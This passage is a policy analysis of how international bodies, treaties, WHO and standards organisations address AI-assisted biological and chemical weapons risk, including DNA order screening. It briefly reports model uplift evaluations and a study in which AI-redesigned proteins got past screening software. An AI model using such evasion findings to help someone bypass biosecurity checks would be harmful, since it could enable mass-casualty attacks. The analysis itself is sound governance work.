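The report by Bengio and colleagues assesses evidence and does not recommend policy. For example, it describes synthesis screening but does not recommend that governments require it.

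Policymakers face what has been called an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may choose measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worse in biology because some of the evidence is secret and some would be illegal to collect.

### What the 2026 edition found on biological and chemical risks

Bengio and colleagues found that leading AI systems match or exceed experts on many written tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. The models can also give some of the practical advice that people usually learn only in a laboratory. These findings agree with AISI's exam results and are equally weak evidence about laboratory work.

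The evidence on how much this helps people in practice is mixed. Unlike the early uplift studies, a more recent one published by Anthropic found that models without the usual safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm this. Their edition covers research published before December 2025, so it does not include the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. That trial's null result on its main measure would make the evidence look more mixed.

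The 2026 edition explains well why the evidence is so poor. Researchers who test whether AI helps with weapons development, or publish the results, might accidentally break national-security law or violate the BWC, so they tend to use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Nobody knows exactly how well success at these tasks predicts success with a weapon. Governments also classify much of what they know, especially about how other states use AI.

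Most evaluations test one system at a time, while a real project could use several together. Bengio and colleagues can't say whether this leads evaluators to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Chemical weapons have received less attention than biological ones. Companies also vary widely in how much detail they give when reporting their results.

Experts also disagree about whether trained people or beginners gain more from AI. This matters for policy because safeguards that refuse suspicious requests may stop a beginner who depends on the answer, but a trained scientist can often get the same information from colleagues or the literature.

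Bengio and colleagues count some biological AI tools, such as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology, so one chapter of their report covers chatbots, biological tools and the agents that operate them. They found that protections for specialised tools tend to lag behind those for chatbots. It was still unclear how much a chat interface adds to the risk by making access easier, especially for beginners.

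They discuss defences well beyond the models, including disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and better laboratory security. They think using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines is probably an important part of the answer because the current safeguards on models are limited. They come no closer to giving advice than this, and they leave the hardest decision, whether to restrict open biological tools or support their development, to governments.

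### How the findings changed from 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied heavily on tests of written plans, many of them run by AI companies themselves. It cites OpenAI's finding that evaluators rated plans by its o1 model above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. Evaluators also preferred o1's laboratory instructions to the experts' in 80% of comparisons, up from 55% for GPT-4. OpenAI therefore raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium", judging that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It had not assessed how useful o1 was to novices.

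The 2025 report identified no published test of how well novices did laboratory work with a language model's instructions, but the 2026 report cited Anthropic's study of stand-in tasks. By then, several developers had also strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, and researchers had used AI to design a working virus that infects bacteria.

The 2025 edition concluded that the evidence "suggests that general-purpose AI amplifies weapons risks", for novices and experts alike. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues stress the substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the risk at all, given how hard it is to obtain materials and do the practical work. Their claim about the overall risk became weaker even though their findings on what models know became stronger. This is reasonable, because research on the models has added little to what is known about the people who might misuse them.

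The 2026 edition gives accidents less attention than the 2025 edition did. The 2025 edition warned that models' laboratory instructions often left out crucial safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, and that this could cause serious accidents. The 2026 edition treats biology under malicious use and doesn't return to this finding. The problem may be smaller with newer models, but the 2026 chapter has no evidence either way.

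Governments have not made much use of the report at the summits it was written for. The ministers at Seoul resolved to support further editions, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it. British and Indian ministers both wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The declaration from the summit his government hosted later that month includes no such thresholds. Officials can still use the report in their own countries, where most biosecurity decisions are made.

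### The G7's code and the OECD's questions

In October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code asks developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The risks it lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, such as the possibility that AI could make it easier for non-state actors to develop weapons. Leaders at the Seoul summit referred to the code in their declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published.

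The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs the reporting system for the code. Since 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Companies describe how they classify and test for risks, whether they use independent experts and how they protect their models from theft. The questions are general, and at its launch the form had no separate set about biological weapons, so companies could decide how much to say about them.

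The first companies to report included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Japanese telecommunications companies and other businesses that mostly use AI or build smaller systems. The frontier developers' answers on severe risks draw largely on their safety frameworks, which already cover biological and chemical weapons, so an outsider who has read those frameworks will learn little more about biology. The form could reveal more about a company without a framework.

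The OECD publishes what companies submit without checking whether it is true. The reports are still useful for comparing companies, since they all answer the same questions. They would be more useful for biology if the form required each frontier developer to say which biological tests it had run, who had checked them and what result would have stopped the release. The AI Office can already demand such information but doesn't have to publish it.

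### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a political forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and are to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Like the International AI Safety Report, this report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. In the Dialogue, governments, companies, scientists and others discuss the findings.

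The General Assembly limited this work to the non-military domain, so a state's secret biological weapons programme would be outside the panel's remit, even if it used AI. Whether the remit covers misuse by a terrorist group or a lone attacker is less clear. The panel could reasonably study that risk, because such attackers are not military bodies and the chatbots and biological tools they might misuse are civil products. But a government that wanted to avoid the subject could argue that any discussion of weapons is a military matter. The panel could also reasonably study accidents and the use of AI in disease surveillance.

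The distinction between peaceful uses and weapons doesn't suit biology well, because the same research can serve either medicine or a weapon. A panel that examined only peaceful uses would have to ignore much of what makes the tools difficult to govern. The UN's disarmament work covers weapons, but its experts and the panel's could each assume that the other group was examining AI.

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's panel, which has a wider remit. That division could work, with the panel starting from the report's chapter on biology and concentrating on what it leaves out, such as how countries with few laboratories or poor disease surveillance would cope. Every UN member state has a place in the General Assembly, but only some governments take part in the report or the Network.

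The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for about 40 countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked the meeting to recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. In La Télé's account, he did not include biological weapons. This is weak evidence about the meeting as a whole, because it is one speech on behalf of a coalition concerned with freedom online.

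The Security Council could go further than either body because it deals with threats to peace, military or not, and can place duties on every state, as it did in Resolution 1540. The Council held a briefing on AI on 23 September 2026. It is unclear whether biology came up in that briefing, in the panel's first output or in the wider discussions at Geneva.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty among these agreements. It opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. States that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those three values.

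The convention doesn't mention biological weapons. It lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. It doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that aren't yet available for use. The security exemption would probably cover a classified government test of a model's biological abilities, and it might cover some work on defences against biological attack.

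The exemption protects the state's own activities and wouldn't automatically cover a company that sells a chatbot to the public. A government could regulate a model that might help someone start an epidemic by treating it as a threat to the right to life. But the convention leaves states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the BWC or the EU's AI Act would give a government more direct support for acting.

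The table compares all of these bodies and agreements.

| Body or agreement | Mention of biology | Power | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Names biotechnology as an area of special concern | None over developers | Declaration; started the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Names biological weapons and the BWC | None over developers | Ministerial statement and a plan for common thresholds |
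| Paris summit, 2025 | None | None over developers | Statement, without American or British support |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | None | None over developers | Declaration and voluntary platforms |
| International AI Safety Report | A chapter on biological and chemical risks | None; makes no recommendations | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | CBRN risks in the code; general questions in the form | None; companies take part voluntarily | Companies' published answers |
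| UN scientific panel | Unclear | None; non-military matters only | Yearly report |
| UN Global Dialogue | Unclear | None; non-military matters only | First meeting in July 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | None | Binds states that ratify it, with an exemption for national security | Treaty |

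## Do the biological weapons treaty and the World Health Organization deal with AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states from making biological weapons by any method, so it already covers weapons made with the help of AI. But it has no inspectors and no scientific advisory body, and its members have been negotiating since 2023 over how to fill these gaps. The World Health Organization (WHO) would have a central role in an outbreak, whatever its cause. Its guidance on AI is about medical care, and its guidance on misuse covers the life sciences in general and includes little about AI models.

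### Why the treaty covers weapons made with AI

The BWC has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Article I bars them from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bars them from having weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it applies to a toxin designed on a computer as well as one from a plant.

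Under the biological weapons treaty, everything relevant is forbidden unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings for a network of non-governmental groups, explains this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, and the negotiators of the early 1970s did not have to foresee AI.

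Under the same criterion, the BWC does not forbid AI systems such as chatbots and protein-design tools, because they have many peaceful uses. A government that used one to design a weapon would be developing a weapon, and so would break the treaty before producing anything. It is less clear whether earlier research would break the treaty, because Article I does not list research among the forbidden activities.

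The BWC binds states, not companies or individuals. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent forbidden work on its territory, so a lone attacker would be breaking national law if the country had passed the required legislation. Article III forbids members to transfer agents to anyone, or to help other states or international organisations make them. The ban on such help does not mention terrorist groups, a gap that the Security Council later closed with Resolution 1540.

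### What the chemical weapons treaty has that the BWC lacks

The BWC has no verification system to check whether members are keeping their promises. Negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia did both in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting forbidden work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and the UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such programme. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, so the Council rejected it. The treaty had no neutral inspectors whose findings could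 have settled the matter.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has such inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In the comparison below, the number of chemical treaty members comes from TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), and the BWC's staffing comes from the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

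| | Chemical weapons treaty | Biological weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 193 | 189 |
| Permanent staff | About 500, at the OPCW | Four full-time posts in a support unit, one of them temporary |
| Declarations by members | Compulsory | Yearly forms, with no legal duty to submit them |
| Inspections | Routine at declared sites; also at short notice if a member asks, though none ever has | None |
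| Scientific advice | A standing Scientific Advisory Board | No standing body; a proposal is under negotiation |
| Work on AI | A dedicated expert group, which reported in March 2026 | Speeches, side events and an American proposal |

The OPCW's scientific advisers set up a temporary working group on AI. At its third meeting, in September 2025, members met outside speakers at the organisation's chemistry and technology centre (OPCW, 2025). The group's findings appeared six months later in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The BWC has no standing body of scientists, so its members could not have commissioned anything similar.

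The OPCW's work also covers a small part of biology. Both treaties ban toxins as weapons, and the chemical treaty lists two, ricin and saxitoxin, among its most tightly controlled substances. The OPCW could therefore have a role if AI were used to design a toxin, but not if it were used to design a virus. Even for chemicals, the OPCW inspects plants and stockpiles but has no right to test an AI model or question its developer.

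Copying the chemical system would not solve the BWC's problem. Chemical inspectors can compare the tonnes a plant declares with the tonnes it holds. But microbes multiply, so a small sample can become a large quantity, and a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. It is therefore hard to establish the purpose of the work by counting, and the general purpose criterion depends on that purpose.

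### What the BWC's working group has proposed

In 2022 the BWC's five-yearly review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty, including on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but the group's seventh session ended in December 2025 without an agreed report. The members met again in February and August 2026.

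The draft final report of October 2025 sets out the plan's three main parts. The most relevant to AI is a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. Every member could nominate one expert to a large Review Group, which would produce a yearly overview. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, serving as individuals, would then write findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions and include outside specialists.

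AI would be an obvious subject for one of these temporary groups, as it was at the OPCW. The draft's recommendations refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI, in keeping with the treaty's broad scope. But the experts could only advise, and they might be slow. The Review Group would meet for four days a year and the Reporting Committee for six. The best AI model available when a study began could be out of date before the members read the report. Under the October 2025 draft, a temporary group could start only if no member objected within a set time, so one government could block a study of AI.

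The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a global network of science academies, tested the idea in a simulation in Trieste, with AI as the topic. The rapporteurs came from Iran and Argentina, and a scientist from an American national laboratory played the science adviser. The participants discussed how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation, and informally endorsed a report. They did not try to agree on recommendations, which would have been a harder test.

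A second mechanism would support cooperation in peaceful biology under Article X of the treaty. Twenty states would steer a voluntarily funded programme that could train scientists and improve laboratories and disease surveillance. For many developing countries, this is the main benefit of a stronger treaty. Some delegations insist on equal prominence for the two mechanisms, so progress on scientific advice depends partly on progress on cooperation.

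The third part of the draft, on verification, is the most modest. It would only create another working group to consider inspections, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate allegations. The group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. In August 2026 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, suggested that the 2027 conference might put some of the decisions into effect at once, so that members would not have to wait until 2032.

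The support unit would grow to seven people under the October 2025 draft. In an earlier report for CBW Events, Guthrie estimated that this first phase would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget.

### Who is holding up agreement?

Most members broadly support the plan. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions. It also notes that, a week before the August meeting, their ministers had agreed to cooperate on the BWC.

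Russia has also blocked substantive discussion at the treaty's annual meetings since 2022. It objects to how observers take part, which prevents the members from adopting rules of procedure, as CBW Events (2025) explained. The December 2025 meeting opened and closed on the same day. About a dozen delegations spoke about this, and none openly supported Russia.

But Russia and Iran are not responsible for all the remaining disputes. The hardest dispute is over trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to export biological equipment or materials to them, while exporters insist on their right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. Members also disagree over whether the annual meetings should supervise the new mechanisms, and whether those mechanisms should need consensus for their own decisions.

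The United States raised its own objections in August. It questioned the wording on "legally-binding" measures and opposed letting donors other than member states pay into the cooperation fund, a restriction that would exclude the EU. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China had promoted.

Delegates mark text green if they have accepted it formally and yellow if they have accepted it only in informal talks. By the end of August, 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow, which makes agreement look closer than it is. The remaining text covers the issues governments care about most, and members can withdraw from every agreed paragraph if the whole document fails. On the first day in August, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had already accepted informally.

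### What the meetings have said about AI

Speakers at these meetings have raised AI mainly as a reason to hurry. CBW Events reported that at the opening of the December 2025 session, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, pointed to the speed of scientific and technological advances. In August 2026 Meyer went further, citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and "our collective ability to understand their governance and prevent their misuse".

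Meyer's example is fair, although the working AI-designed viruses that have been published infect only bacteria. It still shows why a treaty that thoroughly reviews science only every five years might miss something important.

Calls for scientific advice also come from outside governments. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) asks states to consider a BWC process that would give members expert support on the risks of AI and other new technologies. INHR, a non-governmental organisation, based the text on a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts, some of whom met during BWC talks in Geneva. The organisations that endorsed it include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Institutions in China, Russia and the United States evidently agree that the treaty needs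 this advice, although their governments disagree about who should give it and how.

### When is the next review conference?

The treaty's next review conference, its tenth, is due in 2027. The members are to set its dates at their annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December 2026. The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December, after which the group's mandate ends.

The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was still optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and members would be back where they were before 2022. Guthrie thinks it would then be hard for the 2027 conference to achieve much, because many states would not want to pay for four more years of talks. Some delegates have begun to wonder about instead using the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of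 biological weapons in war. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so it could support investigations and scientific advice without the argument over aid.

A late deal is possible, because negotiators often hold back concessions until the last hours. But it would give the BWC an advisory body in 2027 at the earliest and lead only to more talks on verification.

### President Trump's AI verification proposal

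In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had ended the previous attempt at verification.

The United States held a side event on the idea at the members' meeting that December. Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary of state for arms control, attended. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) treats his attendance as a sign of high-level political interest but says that many aspects of the proposal remained unresolved. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session do not mention the proposal. There is no public sign that anyone has built such a system or that other members have agreed to use one.

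In February 2026, American diplomats in the working group proposed that the future talks on verification concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include the promises on cooperation, and others pointed out that further articles, such as the ban on transfers, also matter for compliance. The narrow focus would suit a system that looks for forbidden programmes, but it would do less to persuade the countries whose consent the United States needs.

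### What could an AI system establish?

The fullest public case for such monitoring comes from a partisan source, Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a newsletter by Robert Malone, a prominent critic of COVID-19 vaccines. It describes six kinds of data that AI could analyse together:

- public databases of genetic sequences, for signs of engineering
- scientific papers, patents and funding records
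- orders for DNA, equipment and biological materials
- sensors in air and water
- payments and links between organisations
- models of how an outbreak spread, to help tell a natural one from a deliberate one

The strongest argument for such software is that the BWC has nothing like it now. Software could continuously read far more than a small team of analysts could, whereas an inspection shows a site only on a particular day. It could also check whether a country's yearly declaration is consistent with what its scientists publish and what it buys, and a mismatch would give other members a reason to ask questions.

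A mismatch would not prove a violation, though. Under the working group's draft, verification methods should give "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance". The general purpose criterion means that this evidence has to show what the work is for, which data about equipment and genetic sequences seldom do. A system that relied on public information would also have the least data on secret military programmes, which are the most important to detect under the treaty, so finding no mismatch would not prove compliance.

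False alarms would be another problem, because forbidden programmes are presumably very rare. Suppose there were 50,000 laboratories in the world and five were doing forbidden work. A system that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 504 alerts, about 500 of them false. Inspectors could check these alerts, but the BWC has no inspectors. Better data might reduce the errors, but there are too few confirmed programmes to measure the error rate reliably.

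Governments would also have to trust whoever ran the system. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept a finding that one of their laboratories had broken the rules if it came from a model built in the United States, partly on commercial or intelligence data that others could not examine. They could raise the same objection to each other's systems. Malone's newsletter illustrates the difficulty, since its worked example applies the method to a Chinese laboratory and the disputed origins of COVID-19. An international operator with open methods would have more credibility, but the members would need to create and pay for it.

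Some delegations also hold that no verification system works unless it is legally binding. Others accept the need for a binding core but think voluntary measures could reinforce it. AI monitoring fits best into the second view, as a tool to help inspectors decide where to look. If members used it in place of inspectors, it would mostly produce accusations.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI to make biological weapons as disconnected from reality. The working group's record supports some of his pessimism, since after more than three years its members have struggled to agree even on how to organise scientific advice. But the basic prohibition on biological weapons already exists, so governments do not need a new treaty to make AI-assisted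 ones illegal.

### Resolution 1540 and weapons in private hands

Most public concern about AI focuses on terrorists and lone attackers, whom Security Council Resolution 1540 addresses more directly than the BWC does. The Council adopted the resolution in 2004 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every state, including those that have not joined the treaties. States may not support non-state actors in any way if they try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and against helping or financing them.

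The resolution does not mention AI, but it requires states to control "related materials". It defines these to include technology that is covered by a treaty or national control list and could be used to design a weapon. A government could therefore bring a dangerous biological AI tool within the resolution by adding it to its control list. The resolution does not require governments to do this or anyone to test a model before release.

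A Security Council committee monitors how states carry out the resolution, and its mandate runs until November 2032. It reviews national reports, helps match countries that need assistance with those that offer it, and employs a small group of experts. It cannot punish a state that has passed no law. The resolution requires every government to prevent this kind of misuse but leaves enforcement almost entirely to those governments.

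The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous body in Geneva, supplies governments with analysis. It has separate research programmes on weapons of mass destruction and on new technologies such as AI. In 2021 it compared ways to organise a scientific review under the BWC, and much of the current negotiation is about the same choices. Its best-known work on AI concerns military uses, such as autonomous weapons, though it is well placed to study AI and weapons of mass destruction together. UNIDIR can explain options to diplomats but has no role in checking what states or companies do.

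### Does WHO guidance cover the misuse of AI?

WHO has published two sets of guidance that are easy to confuse. One, on AI in health, began with a 2021 report on ethics and governance. WHO added advice on regulation in 2023 and on large generative models in 2024. These documents help governments, developers and hospitals avoid harm to patients, for instance from biased results, wrong advice or leaks of private data. They do not cover how to stop someone from using a model to cause an epidemic.

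WHO's other set of guidance is about misuse and accidents in biology. WHO published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. The framework covers biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of research that could be used for good or harm. Its guidance for governments, research funders, publishers and scientists is entirely voluntary.

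AI-assisted misuse falls within the framework's general scope, but the framework does not explain how to evaluate a model or when to restrict one. Its definition of biosecurity covers biological agents, data, equipment, skills and information. When INHR used this definition in its recommendations, it had to add a sentence to cover AI tools and model weights.

In 2024, WHO updated its guidance on laboratory biosecurity and included AI among the new technologies whose risks laboratories should manage. The guidance is for people who run laboratories, and little of it applies to companies that train chatbots.

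WHO could write guidance that combines the two sets, since it has experts on both subjects and almost every country as a member. This guidance would help health ministries decide whether to buy or host biological AI tools. It would be less useful for testing frontier models, where the British and American AI institutes have access and experience that WHO lacks.

### What WHO does in an outbreak, and what the American withdrawal changes

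WHO's strongest powers come from the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding. A country must tell WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency. The duty applies whether the disease is natural, accidental or deliberate, so it also covers an outbreak someone caused with the help of AI. WHO can ask a government about reports from other sources, and it already uses software to search the news for signs of outbreaks. Its director-general can declare an emergency and recommend measures to other countries.

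These powers do not include inspection. WHO cannot enter a country without permission, and its recommendations do not bind governments. Its task is to contain the disease, and it leaves others to determine who might have caused it.

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had been the organisation's largest contributor, and WHO has cut staff and programmes. The United States had also rejected amendments to the health regulations in July 2025. American agencies can still share information with WHO or directly with other governments, but they do so less predictably since the withdrawal. WHO now has weaker ties to the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, and the United States may hear later about outbreaks abroad.

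The withdrawal also fits badly with Trump's verification proposal. A system for distinguishing natural outbreaks from deliberate ones needs early, reliable disease data from many countries, and WHO is the main international channel for that data.

WHO's remaining members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most difficult part, a system for sharing pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic data in return for access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced a deal, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. More talks are planned for early 2027, with a deadline at the World Health Assembly that May.

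The negotiators are mainly arguing over how to divide the benefits, and the talks are not meant to address AI misuse. But developers also use the genetic data in question to train biological AI tools, so rules on who may receive it, and on what conditions, could affect which tools people can build. Scientists need quick access to the same data to make a vaccine, so any biosecurity restriction on it would slow their work in the emergencies the agreement is meant for.

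## Who sets the standards for AI testing and for screening DNA orders?

Standards bodies write much of the technical detail that laws and treaties leave out. The main international and European committees on AI have concentrated on general methods for managing risk. American guidance covers biology in more detail, but it is voluntary. The rules for screening DNA orders are more specific, and in November 2026 the United States introduced penalties for recipients of federal research money who break them.

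### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

A standard is voluntary until somebody with authority or money requires it. A legislature can require a standard by law, or treat compliance with it as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. A government or business can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't meet it, and a research funder can make it a condition of a grant.

A law can cover every seller in a market, while purchasing rules affect only companies that want to sell to the buyer, and funding conditions affect only those who accept the funding. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares much the same options for screening DNA orders: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to EU research funding and procurement, and compulsory EU-wide rules.

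### Do AI standards mention biology?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote on the texts. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The organisation should assign responsibilities, identify risks, assess the consequences for people and society, choose controls and check whether they work. Another standard, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI.

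Both standards describe a general method and have no separate requirements for biological risk. A conscientious developer of a powerful model would probably consider biology while following them, but would have to decide for itself which abilities to test and which results were too dangerous. Auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a process for managing AI risks, but not that its models passed a biology test.

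JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. These will have more legal weight, because once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the Act. A company can use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets those requirements.

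The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not biological weapons. The request covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, not the general-purpose models that cause most of the concern about biology. Until there are European standards for those models, the Code of Practice, which does name biological risk, serves in their place.

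NIST has written more about biology. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists CBRN information and capabilities among 12 risks. The second draft of its guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025, has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The guidance advises developers to work out who might misuse a model, measure how much the model would add to what those people can already do, protect it from theft, and release it only once the risk is under control.

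That draft predates the American institute's new name and mandate of June 2025, so it may not reflect current policy. It is also not binding. The guidance that deals most directly with biology therefore has little legal force at present. The European standards will be legally enforceable, but they mostly concern other kinds of AI.

An international standard for testing AI models for biological risks would be hard to write. ISO sells its standards to anyone, so the standard could not include sensitive test questions. ISO also usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and by then the models it was written for are obsolete. The standard could still cover slower-changing matters, such as how to choose qualified testers, store dangerous questions safely and report results. The Network's best practice document gives some advice of this kind, though not specifically for biology.

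### What a DNA provider checks

When a company that makes synthetic DNA receives an order, software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Many providers also check customers whose orders are not flagged.

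A match does not mean the customer has done anything wrong. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need part of a dangerous virus and could explain why. The provider can then fill the order, delay it while asking more questions, or refuse it and inform the authorities. Screening orders and following up on matches costs money and sometimes loses a sale, so a company that skips this work has an advantage over its competitors.

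Screening software also needs maintenance. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past the software in computer tests. The software's makers had distributed fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, and the researchers had not shown that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The episode is encouraging because the people who found the weakness worked with those who could repair it. But it also means that a provider that passes a test one year may need new software the next.

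### Who writes the rules for screening

ISO's biotechnology committee, TC 276, wrote the international standard for companies that make genes. The standard, ISO 20688-2, was published in 2024 and is mainly about quality, such as whether the DNA that a customer receives matches the order. It also has biosecurity requirements, including screening sequences and customers. Putting these in a quality standard is useful because a university or drug company can write the standard into a purchasing contract. ISO does not inspect providers, so someone else has to check that they comply.

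The industry has had its own protocol for longer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, asks its members to screen sequences and customers. According to Gammack, the consortium based this protocol on US government guidance. He considers it useful but "largely an honor system", because members have only promised one another to follow it and companies outside the group haven't agreed to it at all.

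The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, began work in 2024. It offers free, open-source software for screening DNA orders, called the Common Mechanism, but cannot require anyone to use it. Small providers can use the software instead of buying or building their own, so cost is less of an excuse for not screening.

Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building this tool, now runs the DNA programme at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the new team's ambitious targets. By 2030, the team wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) to screen orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern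 in realistic tests, while DNA remains cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.

Monrad and colleagues expect that many current screening protocols will need updating because of AI agents and new laboratory techniques. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less reliable. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

### How the American rules changed

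US rules for screening DNA orders began as advice. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. President Biden's executive order on AI later led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology.

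As a condition of federal life sciences funding, the 2024 framework required researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed it, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. Providers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, for sequences of concern. They could choose their own software but were expected to apply NIST's standards where these existed (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). A stricter version of the framework was due on 13 October 2026.

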